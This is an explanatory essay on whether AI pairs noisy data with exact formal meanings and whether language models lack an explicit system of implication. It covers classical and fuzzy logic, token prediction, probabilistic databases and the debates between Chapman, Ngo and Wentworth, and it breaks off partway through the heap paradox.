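# Fuzzy Data and Crisp Semantics: Do Language Models Lack an Explicit System of Meaning and Implication?

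## Data, meaning and implication

"Fuzzy data and crisp semantics" is a short name for a two-part criticism of artificial intelligence (AI). The first claim is that AI systems combine noisy data (records or text that may be wrong or incomplete) with exact formal meanings, when they should combine exact data with meanings that allow degrees. The second is that language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no explicit system that fixes what their sentences mean and what follows from them, so nobody should rely on their reasoning.

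Whether either half is right depends a good deal on what "semantics", "implication" and "explicit" mean. Logic has precise definitions for the first two, but "explicit" is harder to define.

### Meaning and entailment

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) describes syntax as the grammar or structure of a language and semantics as the meaning of its words, phrases and sentences. Logicians separate the two more sharply because they build their languages from scratch. A formal language starts as a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, and the strings have no meaning until someone supplies a semantics. *Solving complex problems with large language models* (Koller, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a semantics must deal with truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence is true.

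The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out the standard way to give meaning to the sentences in a simple argument such as "all A are B; x is A; so x is B". An interpretation consists of a domain, which is any non-empty collection of things, and an assignment. The assignment specifies which thing in the domain the name x stands for, and which set of things in the domain goes with each of the predicates "is A" and "is B". The sentence "x is A" is true if the thing x stands for belongs to the set for A. "All A are B" is true if everything in the set for A also belongs to the set for B.

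In logic, an interpretation represents a situation exactly. "Crisp semantics" means only that every sentence is either true or false in each interpretation. Other systems allow truth values between true and false, and the essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* defends them.

*Logical Consequence*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines one sentence as following from others if logic alone guarantees that it is true whenever all of them are. This relation is called entailment, and "implication" in the argument about language models means the same thing. Premises entail a conclusion if no interpretation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. The small argument meets this condition. If both premises are true in an interpretation, then the thing x stands for is in the set for A, and everything in the set for A is in the set for B, so the thing x stands for is in the set for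 B. This reasoning uses no facts about the domain, so it works for every domain.

The argument form "all A are B; x is B; so x is A" is invalid. In a domain containing Socrates and a horse, if A is the set of men, B is the set of mortal things, and x stands for the horse, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. One such counterexample is enough to show that the form is invalid, however many other examples have true premises and a true conclusion. The argument is still invalid when x stands for Socrates, even though its premises and conclusion are then all true.

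Nobody can check every interpretation, since there are infinitely many. Logicians therefore use rules of derivation, which depend only on the form of the sentences, so they can be applied without knowing what A, B or x stand for. First they rewrite "all A are B" as "for every y, if y is A then y is B". Universal elimination lets them replace y with any name, here x, which yields "if x is A then x is B". Modus ponens lets them derive Q from "if P then Q" and P. Here P is "x is A", the second premise, so the result is "x is B".

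Rules about the shape of sentences do not obviously preserve truth. A set of rules is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it derives everything they entail. A system can have one property without the other. Modus ponens alone is sound but incomplete, because it cannot derive the conclusion of the small argument without universal elimination. A rule that let a system derive any sentence would make it complete but worthless, because it would also derive sentences that the premises do not entail.

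The usual rules for classical first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if", are both sound and complete. The proof of soundness uses induction on the number of steps. Each rule leads only from truths to truths, so a chain of steps of any length does too. Completeness is harder to prove, and Kurt Gödel published the proof in 1930. His theorem guarantees that a derivation exists for every valid argument in this language, but not that anyone will find it.

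Soundness also doesn't guarantee that the premises are true, and valid steps from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. Contradictory premises are worse, because in classical logic a sentence and its negation together entail every sentence, so a single pair of contradictory records would entail any conclusion.

All of this concerns formal languages, but people do most of their reasoning in natural ones, which can be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two readings that brackets would distinguish. Gottlob Frege and Gottfried Leibniz held, at least in part, that formal languages should replace natural ones for reasons like this. W. V. O. Quine wanted to tidy up natural language for serious work. Others treat a formal language as a mathematical model of a natural one, idealised but useful,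 like point masses in physics.

A further gap, which bears more directly on language models, is that many everyday inferences do not depend on words like "all" and "if". Alongside the syllogism about Socrates, Koller gives a pair of sentences from a 2018 dataset. In the first, people at the other end of Pennsylvania Avenue began to line up for a White House tour. In the second, people formed a line at the end of Pennsylvania Avenue. The second roughly follows from the first, but no rule above derives it without added premises about what "line up" means. An explicit system of implication for English would need a very large number of stated word meanings as well as its rules of inference.

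### How a language model produces text

A language model has no such stock. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. Strictly, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The network takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. In their example, the input "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the next run gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

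Whoever runs the model can change these probabilities by setting the "temperature", T. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* defines each token's probability as exp(s/T) divided by the sum of these values over all tokens, where s is the network's score for the token. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them. In the example, "all" would rise from 0.44 to about 0.58 and "that" would fall from 0.08 to about 0.02. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes chance.

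The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which may number in the billions or trillions. Pretraining adjusts these parameters over an enormous body of text so that the tokens that came next get higher probabilities. In the process, the network learns much more than which token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the last word of "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers" can teach a network that roses are a kind of flower. The network can learn "All roses are flowers", which has the form "all A are B", without anyone writing it into the system.

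Developers then train the network further. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe one stage that uses example prompts with suitable responses and another that uses responses people have ranked. Developers also use rewards to train the network on problems with checkable answers. In the simplest scheme in *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, and the training makes high-reward outputs more likely. An invalid derivation that reaches the correct answer therefore gets the same reward as a valid one. Other schemes score individual steps, for instance by whether they apply a rule of inference correctly.

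Training by reward has produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one method. The Chinese company DeepSeek started the model off with thousands of collected examples of readable, conversational thinking, then applied rewards. An earlier version without those examples reasoned well, but its written steps were hard to read and mixed languages. The steps are ordinary tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next. According to Millière and Buckner, this lets a model solve problems that have too many dependent steps for a single run through the network.

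The input to a language model is exact. Each token is one item from a fixed list, and no token is partly "all" and partly "the". The text may be wrong about the world, but the string of tokens is still definite. The output is drawn according to probabilities. These are probabilities of tokens, not degrees of truth, so the figure of 0.44 for "all" does not make any sentence 44 per cent true. They also do not convert easily into confidence in a claim. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's argument that the step from token probabilities to degrees of belief in what a sentence means faces an intractable "bridging problem".

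A likely continuation of a text is not necessarily entailed by it, even with greedy decoding. It does not follow that a language model cannot deduce. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a finished network only predicts tokens because it was pretrained to predict them. The inference fails because models are trained further after pretraining, and because the objective that shaped a network does not fully describe what the network computes.

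### Three senses of "explicit"

The claim that language models have no explicit system of implication could mean that the rules are missing from the program, from the output, or from anything a researcher could find inside the network. How accurate the claim is depends on which of these is meant.

Rules written in the program are the clearest case. Older symbolic systems such as Cyc, as Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains, keep their rules in source code or in a database. Such a system retrieves the relevant rule or fact while it processes a question, and it gives the answer it does because of what it retrieved. A language model on its own has nothing of the kind. Its program specifies arithmetic on parameters, and no line of it contains modus ponens. If "explicit" means this, the claim is plainly true of the bare model. It stops being true of the whole system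 once someone attaches a solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules. (There is a neighbouring use of the word that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023), explicit knowledge is what an expert states outright, and implicit knowledge is what reasoning then extracts from it.)

Rules and inferences can also appear in the output. A reasoning model may write "all A are B, x is A, so x is B" before it answers, and a reader can check that step against the rules of logic. That check is useful, but the written step may not have produced the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little effect on whether the final answer is right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

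Finally, researchers may be able to recover a rule from the network's internal states. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a network should favour "are" over "is". Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to work out from the network's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. So the researchers erase the information and check whether the network still favours the correct verb form. If agreement breaks down, they have good evidence that the network relied on that information.

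Budding takes the term "tacit knowledge" from the philosopher Martin Davies and uses it for rules that no one can read off the system but that describe structures that cause its behaviour. Budding also allows that such a rule might count as explicit in another sense, since an interpreter could in principle state it. Under either label, recovering a rule of inference from a network would show that the network uses something like that rule, but not that the rule is sound or that the network always applies it.

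Correct answers alone do not show which rule a model conforms to. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers on ordinary pictures may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils do. Only an unusual case, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, separates the two. Similarly, suppose a model meets "all A are B; x is A" a thousand times and always answers "x is B". It could be conforming to universal elimination and modus ponens, or to a cruder rule that assigns x whichever category the premises have not yet assigned to it. Given "all A are B; x is B", the cruder rule yields "x is A", which does not follow, as the earlier horse example showed.

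## Noisy data with exact meanings, and the reverse

The claim that AI pairs noisy data with exact meanings, and should do the reverse, involves two separate choices. Data can be exact or noisy, and semantics can be crisp or fuzzy. In fuzzy semantics, a sentence can be true to a degree or have borderline cases. There are examples of all four pairings of data and semantics.

| | Crisp semantics | Fuzzy semantics |
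|---|---|---|
| **Exact data** | A payroll database | A travel recommender that grades listed prices as "cheap" |
| **Noisy data** | A probabilistic database of facts extracted from web pages | A camera system that grades defects in screws as "severe" |

The University of Washington's *Management of Probabilistic Data* describes databases as having a "deterministic semantics", in which an item either is in the data set or is not. This suits ordinary uses, such as a company's own payroll records, but works less well for a program that gathers facts from many places, because two sources may contradict each other or list the same person under different names.

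Both fuzzy examples come from *Applying Answer Set Programming with Fuzzy Membership Functions*, by Ferragina, Galati and colleagues. In their rule language, a property such as price has labels ("cheap", "medium", "expensive"), and each label has a membership function that turns a number into a degree between 0 and 1. The travel program has the exact price of a flight, but the flight is cheap to some degree. That degree also depends on the customer, since $200 is a medium price for a rich customer and very expensive for someone on a low income.

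Their main case is a prototype for inspecting screws on a production line. Image-processing software estimates the size and shape of a defect, and may get them wrong. The program then grades the defect as small, moderate or severe. The last step is still crisp because a screw either goes in the bin or doesn't, so the program applies a cutoff to the degree.

### Querying a database that may be wrong

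Probabilistic databases are the clearest example of noisy data with crisp semantics, the pairing that the slogan criticises. Dalvi, Ré and Suciu, in *Probabilistic Databases* (2008), define one as a set of "possible worlds", each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. Each world is an ordinary database, in which every record is either present or absent. The probability of an answer to a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it is an answer.

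Their example uses DbLife, a system that extracts facts about database researchers from the web. It lists three possible employers for a researcher called Fred: the University of Washington (probability 0.3), the University of Wisconsin (0.2) and Yahoo! Research (0.5). Only one of these can be right. It also has two records of Fred's work for the VLDB conference, as session chair (0.2) and as a member of the programme committee (0.8), and either, both or neither may be right. The full example has four researchers, with three, two, two and one possible employers, and five service records, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 2⁵ = 384 possible worlds.

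Suppose someone asks which employers have a researcher who did some service for VLDB. Yahoo! Research is an answer in exactly those worlds where Fred works there and held at least one of the two roles. The probability that he held at least one is 1 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.84, and multiplying by 0.5, the probability that he works there, gives 0.42. Wisconsin and Washington have probabilities of about 0.58 and 0.41, because another researcher, John, may work at either and probably served too. The three probabilities sum to more than 1 because several employers can qualify in the same world.

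A database engine can easily get this wrong by first joining Fred's employer to each of his roles, which gives one Yahoo! row with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and another with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it then merges the rows as though they were independent, it gets 1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46, which is wrong because both rows depend on Fred working for Yahoo!. Merging the two roles before joining them to the employer gives the correct 0.42.

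On an ordinary database, both orders of work return the same answer, so an engine can use either. On a probabilistic database, the engine must look for what Dalvi and colleagues call a "safe" plan, and some queries have none. For one large class of queries without a safe plan, computing the exact probabilities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Systems then usually approximate the probabilities, for instance by sampling worlds at random.

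Pairing noisy data with exact meanings takes a lot of computation, but it is semantically coherent. "Fred works for Yahoo! Research" is true or false in each possible world, so we can find its probability by adding up the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. Entailment still constrains these probabilities, because a conclusion is at least as probable as the conjunction of the premises that entail it.

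Fuzzy semantics would not help with Fred, because the doubt is about which employer he has, not what "works for" means. Insisting on exact data is not always sensible either, because cleaning data costs money and taking sensor readings uses battery power. Dalvi and colleagues describe a system that saved power by answering many queries from a probabilistic model instead of taking new readings. In privacy applications, people add imprecision on purpose.

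### Uncertainty and vagueness

The difference between the two kinds of doubt is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose a surveyor measures a flat at 48 square metres, with a standard error of 3, and a housing rule counts a flat as small if it is under 50. The cutoff is two thirds of a standard error above the measurement. If the errors are normally distributed and we know nothing else about the flat, the probability that it is small is about 0.75. This is uncertainty, because the rule is clear but nobody knows the exact area.

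Now suppose the area is exactly 48 square metres and "small" has no cutoff. A fuzzy semantics might make "the flat is small" fully true up to 40 square metres and fully false from 60, with the degree of truth falling evenly in between. At 48 the degree is (60 − 48) / 20 = 0.6. This intermediate degree comes from the vagueness of "small", which remains even when we know all the facts about the flat.

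If a better instrument, with a standard error of 1, also reads 48, the probability that the flat is under 50 square metres rises to about 0.98. If it reads 51, the probability falls. The degree to which a flat of exactly 48 square metres is small stays at 0.6 however good the instrument is. A laser measure could settle a bet on whether the flat is under 50 square metres, but no measurement would settle a bet on whether it is "really" small. Degrees also combine by different rules from probabilities.

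Both doubts can occur together. With the original instrument and the fuzzy meaning, the average degree is still about 0.6. But the flat could easily be 45 square metres, with a degree of 0.75, or 51, with a degree of 0.45. If a system reports only "0.6", its users can't tell that another measurement might change the answer.

Fuzzy semantics removes the jump at a cutoff, though the choice of 40 and 60 is still arbitrary. With a cutoff at 50, a flat of 49.9 square metres is small and one of 50.1 is not, whereas their degrees of smallness under the fuzzy semantics differ by only 0.01. Ferragina and colleagues object to rigid thresholds because a tiny change in the input can abruptly change the outcome.

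### Which systems the claim describes

The slogan fits systems like DbLife. It also fits many knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, when a program has extracted the facts from text. Probabilistic logic, which attaches probabilities to statements in a formal language, also fits well.

*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) is a recent example of probabilistic logic. It extends a 2024 system that could represent "and", "or" and general implications, but lacked negation and ran only on logical forms people wrote by hand. The newer work aims to add negation and to produce the logical forms from natural language. One claimed advantage of the 2024 system is that it does not hallucinate, because a user can trace every conclusion through an explicit chain of reasoning. But if the system misreads a sentence, its conclusion may be false even though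 a user can trace every step.

The description "fuzzy data and crisp semantics" fits language models badly, mainly because a bare language model has no formal semantics, crisp or otherwise, unless someone supplies one, and nobody does. Its data are noisy only in the sense that much of the training text is false or incomplete.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that a language model has no intentions to fix what its sentences say. Suppose Sita says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old she babysits, who is 130 centimetres tall. She means that he is tall for a boy of five, which is true, and her intention fixes that comparison. On this argument, nothing fixes what the sentence says when a language model writes it, unless the model takes the comparison from the user's prompt. That is a large exception, since chatbots nearly always answer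 a prompt, and the premise about intentions is disputable. Vagueness is a separate problem from context, because even after everyone agrees to compare Malik with other boys of five, there is no exact height at which "quite tall" begins.

The original argument's complaint about crisp meanings therefore applies to systems with a formal semantics, such as probabilistic databases, while its complaint about missing rules applies to systems without one, such as bare language models. Both complaints can't apply to the same component, because its meanings can't be too exact and also unstated.

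A system that combines a language model with a solver can have a problem in each component. The language model might turn a document into formal statements, some of them wrong, and the solver might then treat every statement as simply true or false. *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes a closer combination, where the language model is part of the interpretation function that gives sentences their truth values. Its logic is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not entail every sentence. This is useful because language models are often inconsistent.

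On the most charitable reading, the two complaints together amount to a request for meanings that are both stated and graded, applied to facts that someone has checked. Databases and probabilistic logics have stated meanings, but usually not graded ones. Language models use words like "tall" flexibly, but nobody has stated the rules they use. The request is at least coherent, because the screw-inspection program has explicit rules and membership functions and still produces degrees. Whether graded meanings would make language models more reliable is a practical question.

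### An estimate of what fuzzy methods would add

The slogan has no clear published origin. The closest argument in print is in Kosheleva and Kreinovich's *All We (and LLMs) Need Is Fuzzy* (2025). They think language models use only the facts, the "crisp" part of human knowledge, and leave out the imprecise knowledge that experts express in words like "small".

Kosheleva and Kreinovich compare this with a problem that the control engineer Lotfi Zadeh met in the 1960s. Supposedly optimal automatic controllers often did worse than human controllers, who could explain their methods only in imprecise words. Zadeh invented fuzzy techniques to turn those words into precise control strategies. They estimate that language models lack about 80 per cent of the information they need, and that fuzzy knowledge could supply about 78 per cent.

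Neither figure is sound. Kosheleva and Kreinovich get the 80 per cent by subtracting from 100 a correlation of about 20 per cent between predicted and real prices of gold and other precious metals. The title of the chapter they cite for the correlation concerns stochastic gradient descent, a method of training networks, and does not mention language models. A correlation is also not a share of information. Statisticians usually square it to find how much of the variation a linear prediction accounts for, which here would be 4 per cent, leaving a gap of 96.

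Metal prices are also a poor test of common sense. LBMA (2026), the trade association for the London bullion market, reported that analysts' average forecast for gold in 2025 was $2,735.33. The actual average was $3,431.54, above the top of every analyst's range. In *Gold Price Dynamics*, Pflaumer models gold as a geometric random walk, in which each percentage change is independent of earlier ones. If that model is right, nobody could predict the changes from past prices.

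Kosheleva and Kreinovich derive the 78 per cent from cuts of a membership function at different levels, without using any facts about language models. In the flat example, the cut at 0.5 is the set of all flats up to 50 square metres. They assume that people can distinguish nine levels, the upper end of the psychologists' rule of "seven plus or minus two". They give the nine cuts weights of 1, 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 0, which add up to 4.5. The cut with weight 1 counts as crisp and the other 3.5 as fuzzy, and 3.5 / 4.5 is about 0.78.

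With n evenly spaced levels, this method always gives a fuzzy share of 1 − 2/n. Seven levels would give 71 per cent and five would give 60, so the result mostly reflects the choice of nine levels. The cuts also overlap, because every flat in a stricter cut is also in the looser ones, so adding them counts some information several times. Even if both percentages were right, their similarity would not show that the missing information is the fuzzy information.

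The way Kosheleva and Kreinovich define a degree has a deeper problem. In their definition, a value of 1 means that we are absolutely sure that something has the property, and lower values mean less confidence. This treats vagueness as uncertainty. But even when we know that a flat measures exactly 48 square metres, its degree of smallness is still 0.6. Kosheleva and Kreinovich call their estimates crude and admit that they don't know how to put fuzzy knowledge into a language model. In a talk on the same argument, they add that better estimates would be desirable.

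Other researchers have tried to combine language models with fuzzy logic. The review *Fuzzy logic in large language models* cites systems for answering students' questions and marking database exercises. *FLAIR* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on mathematics problems. In this system, a language model scores its draft solution from 0 to 1 on four properties, such as whether the arithmetic is correct. The system then applies fuzzy rules to the scores to choose a repair, for example breaking the solution into smaller steps.

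The fuzzy-logic method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 76.9 to 81.2 per cent, but a competing method without fuzzy logic reached 80.4. The older GPT-4 gained much more, going from 48.9 to 82.2, against 64.2 for the only other method with a reported result. However, arithmetic is either right or wrong, and Wu and colleagues interpret a low score as a high probability of a calculation error. The scores express uncertainty about the solution, so the gains are not evidence that graded word meanings help.

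The premise that language models use only precise knowledge is doubtful too. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers from 0 to 100 to eleven expressions such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", and compared the results with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. Their numbers tended to be higher, and the largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about that word, which some put near 0 and others near 50. The results show that the models have learned a good deal about how people use imprecise words, although the numbers are not membership functions.

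Acting on such words seems to be harder. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten words such as "slightly", "substantially" or "drastically" to say how much more, and had it set the percentage. The ten words produced only five different median settings, and "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50 per cent. The model kept the broad differences in strength but lost several of the finer ones. When Tabach also gave the current setting, it usually affected the model's answer much more than the word did, and from a starting point of 75 per cent all ten words led to a median of 80. People might also make smaller changes when there is less room, but Tabach has not yet tested the ten words on people.

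Kosheleva and Kreinovich have also published diagnoses that are hard to reconcile with this one. *Large Language Models, Seven Plus Minus Two Law, Fuzzy Logic, Zipf Law*, which they wrote with Svitek, attributes hallucinations mainly to weak logic, since a model may have a fact that contradicts its answer and fail to compare the two. This explanation matches the complaint about missing implication but does not involve a lack of fuzzy meanings.

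Kreinovich, Kosheleva and colleagues (2026), in *All Modern AI Needs Is Intuitionistic Fuzzy*, hold that AI tools already handle degrees of confidence at the level of traditional fuzzy logic but lack a "don't know" answer. If a network's exponentiated scores for "yes" and "no" are 2 and 1, the usual formula gives them two thirds and one third, the same as it would for 200 and 100. The paper proposes adding a constant to the total and assigning its share to "don't know". With a constant of 3, "don't know" gets a half in the weak case and about 1 per cent in the strong one. This could help when evidence is thin, but it again addresses uncertainty and would leave the degree of the 48-square-metre flat unchanged.

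## Meaning that comes in degrees

Replacing crisp meanings with fuzzy ones makes sense only if crisp semantics handles ordinary words badly and a system can still draw conclusions from partly true sentences. David Chapman and Richard Ngo, who both write about rationality online, have argued that ordinary sentences are rarely simply true or false, though neither recommends adopting fuzzy logic.

### Sort-of truths

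In the online book Meaningness, Chapman calls most true statements "sort-of truths", which may be true enough for practical purposes, true in theory, or true other things being equal. These are a problem for logic because deduction only guarantees that absolutely true premises lead to absolutely true conclusions. Suppose "all ravens are black" is sort-of true because every raven is very dark grey. If Huginn is a raven, then "Huginn is black" is sort-of true as well. But suppose most ravens are perfectly black and a few are magenta. "All ravens are black" is still sort-of true, but Huginn might be magenta, in which case "Huginn is black" is false.

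So adding "sort of true" to logic as a third value would not help much. Standard fuzzy logic handles the ravens better, because it gives "all ravens are black" the degree to which the least black raven is black. That degree is high if they are all dark grey and 0 if one is magenta. In both cases Huginn is black to at least that degree, so the inference about him is safe. But saying that all ravens are black with a few exceptions then requires a different kind of statement, such as one about proportions.

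Chapman's main example is a conversation about a refrigerator. Someone asks whether there is any water in it, and a friend says yes. The first person can't see any, and the friend explains that it is "in the cells of the eggplant". In Meaningness' *Purpose of meaning*, Chapman says that it depends whether the friend told the truth, and that this is the wrong question to ask.

Chapman also uses the eggplant example to argue against probability. It is almost certain that "there is water in the refrigerator" is sort of true, and almost certain that it is sort of false, so the two probabilities add up to nearly 2. This isn't really a problem for probability, because a statement can be both sort of true and sort of false. Similarly, the probability that a shirt is partly red and the probability that it is partly blue don't have to add up to 1.

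The eggplant example doesn't support fuzzy semantics either. In Meaningness' *Clouds and eggplants*, Chapman says explicitly that there is no grey area between water and non-water here, and that what counts as water depends on what you want it for. The right answer is no for someone who is thirsty and yes for someone asking whether the refrigerator contains any H₂O at all, so an answer of 0.5 would be wrong for both.

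Chapman argues against numerical degrees of truth in the Meaningness chapter on shades of grey. Suppose "Alain is bald" is 0.7384261 true. The number is useful only if we can learn something new by doing arithmetic on such numbers, and Chapman doubts that any arithmetic could combine them meaningfully. It is also hard to say what would make "maroon is a red" truer than "a gboma is an eggplant" (the gboma is a related plant). Even baldness depends on more than the number of hairs. A man whose 10,000 hairs grow mainly at the back may look mostly bald, while a woman with only 8,000 spread over her whole head may just seem to have thin hair.

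These are good objections to fuzzy semantics as a general theory of meaning. They are much weaker where meaning depends mostly on one measurable property, such as the size of a flat, and Chapman accepts that people use numerical degrees effectively in some fields. Chapman's own account of how people reason is closer to crisp semantics. People pick out statements that are sort of true, treat them as absolutely true, and then judge whether the conclusion is true enough for their purpose. Medicinal chemists, for example, use a sharp cutoff of 500 daltons because molecules above it are mostly too big to make good drugs, but they know the rule has exceptions.

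### Ngo's essay and the replies to it

Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* argues against the view that we should ideally reason by assigning probabilities to propositions that are either true or false. Ngo gives four reasons to allow values in between. Words like "large" are vague. Approximations, such as "the grocery store is 500 metres away", are loosely true but strictly false. Other sentences, like the one about the refrigerator, depend on context. And some sentences are closer to nonsense than to falsehood. Negating a false sentence gives a true one, such as "there isn't a tiger in my house", but "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is still meaningless with a "don't" added.

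Ngo admits that a single scale from 0 to 1 may be too simple for all of this. John Wentworth, an AI researcher who replied to the essay, thinks the scale loses what is interesting in every case. With the grocery store, we want to know how far off the figure of 500 metres might be, which is a distance rather than a degree of truth. With the eggplant, we want to know which context the speaker has in mind, and a number measuring how much the sentence depends on context doesn't identify that context.

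Wentworth's alternative keeps ordinary probability. A statistical model can treat "eggplant" as a cluster of objects with similar features and give each new object a probability of belonging to it. For whole sentences, the model can represent what the speaker meant as a hidden variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly. The words, the conversation so far and anything the speaker says later are evidence about that variable.

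Ngo objected that sometimes there is no fact to be uncertain about. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, but has never considered futures in which people have uploaded their minds to computers or genetically engineered themselves into a new species. There may be no fact about whether those futures count as extinction in the friend's sense. Wentworth replied that a hidden variable can stay uncertain even when the reasoner knows the entire physical state of the world. This works mathematically, but it gives up the ordinary idea that uncertainty is about some fact we don't know.

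In a later comment on the essay, Ngo argued that vagueness cannot be uncertainty because it does not obey the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of at least 0.8 because it is mostly true. By definition, every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, so Wentworth must also give at least 0.8 to "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre", which is plainly false because the Earth has mountains.

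Wentworth can reply that "sphere" has two meanings here. It can mean a perfect sphere, in which case the Earth is not one, or a rough sphere, in which case the points on its surface are only roughly equally far from the centre. The bad conclusion comes from switching meanings partway through the argument. Fuzzy logic has the same problem. If "the Earth is a sphere" is true to degree 0.9, and "if the Earth is a sphere, its surface points are equally far from its centre" is completely true, then the conclusion is at least 0.9 true in all the standard fuzzy logics. So the example is no reason to prefer degrees of truth to probabilities.

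Abram Demski, another AI researcher, took a position between the two. Demski thinks that context-dependent sentences can in principle be restated in a language that doesn't depend on context. "Is there water in the fridge?" becomes something like "Is there a container of fairly pure, easily drinkable water in the fridge?" Demski pointed out that reasoning relies on words keeping the same meaning. When someone uses a word in two senses in one argument, we blame the shift in meaning, not the rule of inference. Chapman would worry that nobody can list in advance all the purposes that might matter. Restating a sentence for a particular conversation is much easier than writing a general theory of what "water" means.

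Yet Demski defended degrees of truth for a different reason, the liar paradox. Calling "This sentence is false" either true or false leads to a contradiction. If truth has degrees and "false" reverses them, the sentence's degree of truth must equal 1 minus itself, so it is 0.5. Adding only one middle value is not enough, because "this sentence is either false or half true" then creates a new paradox. A full scale from 0 to 1 avoids this, but only if no expression in the language picks out one exact degree and excludes those close to it. The argument is serious, but it concerns sentences about their own truth and has little to do with vague words such as "tall" or "expensive".

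Ngo has since said that it was a mistake to begin the essay with fuzzy truth values, because most formal accounts of them seem "pretty useless". Ngo meant mainly to argue that we should reason with whole models of the world, which can be nearer to the truth or further from it. Newton's mechanics is not fully true, but it is much closer to the truth than Aristotle's. There is no accepted definition of this closeness. Karl Popper tried to define it for scientific theories and failed. Machine learning researchers do measure how badly a model predicts, but the result depends heavily on the data they test it on.

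Ngo's proposal also keeps crisp semantics for deduction. In the spherical model of the Earth, every point on the surface is exactly the same distance from the centre. Degrees apply only to how well the model fits the planet.

### Three logics of degrees

To reason with partly true sentences, a system needs rules for working out the degree of truth of a compound sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes a family of logics in which this degree depends only on the degrees of the sentence's parts. The three standard logics in this family have the following rules, where x and y are the degrees of two sentences.

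| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x and y** | the smaller of x and y | x × y | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
| **if x then y**, when x is greater than y | y | y / x | 1 − x + y |
| **if x then y**, otherwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **not x** | 1 if x is 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if x is 0, otherwise 0 | 1 − x |

Suppose "Carles is tall" has degree 0.7 and "Chris is rich" has degree 0.4. "Carles is tall and Chris is rich" then has degree 0.4 in Gödel logic, 0.28 in product logic and 0.1 in Łukasiewicz logic. "If Carles is tall, then Chris is rich" has degree 0.4 in Gödel logic, about 0.57 in product logic and 0.7 in Łukasiewicz logic. All three agree with classical logic when every degree is 0 or 1.

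The rule for "if" follows from the rule for "and". The degree of "if x then y" is the largest number that, combined with x by "and", gives no more than y. In product logic, which multiplies degrees for "and", if x is 0.7 and y is 0.4, then "if x then y" is about 0.57, because 0.7 times 0.57 is about 0.4. This definition keeps modus ponens working. If we use "and" to combine the degrees of "Carles is tall" and "if Carles is tall, then Chris is rich", then "Chris is rich" is at least as true as the result.

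Fuzzy logic can therefore support inference. Its definition of entailment is much like the classical one, in that the conclusion must be completely true whenever all the premises are. For sentences built only from words like "and", "if" and "not", checking validity in Gödel or Łukasiewicz logic is about as hard in the worst case as it is in classical logic.

Adding "all" and "some" makes a bigger difference. Gödel logic still has a complete set of rules, as classical first-order logic does. But Bruno Scarpellini proved in 1962 that no program could list axioms that yield exactly the valid sentences of first-order Łukasiewicz logic with degrees from 0 to 1. Product logic is even harder to axiomatize. Logicians can restore completeness by allowing other sets of truth values or a rule with infinitely many premises, though a solver can't check infinitely many premises. These results limit the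 options for a developer who wants both graded meanings and a complete set of usable rules.

### The heap paradox

The best-known argument for degrees of truth, the sorites paradox, is more than two thousand years old. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it a heap. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* presents this as a long chain of conditionals ("if one grain is not a heap, then two grains are not a heap", and so on), with modus ponens applied at each step. The argument is valid in classical logic, so at least one premise must be false, but it is very hard to say which.

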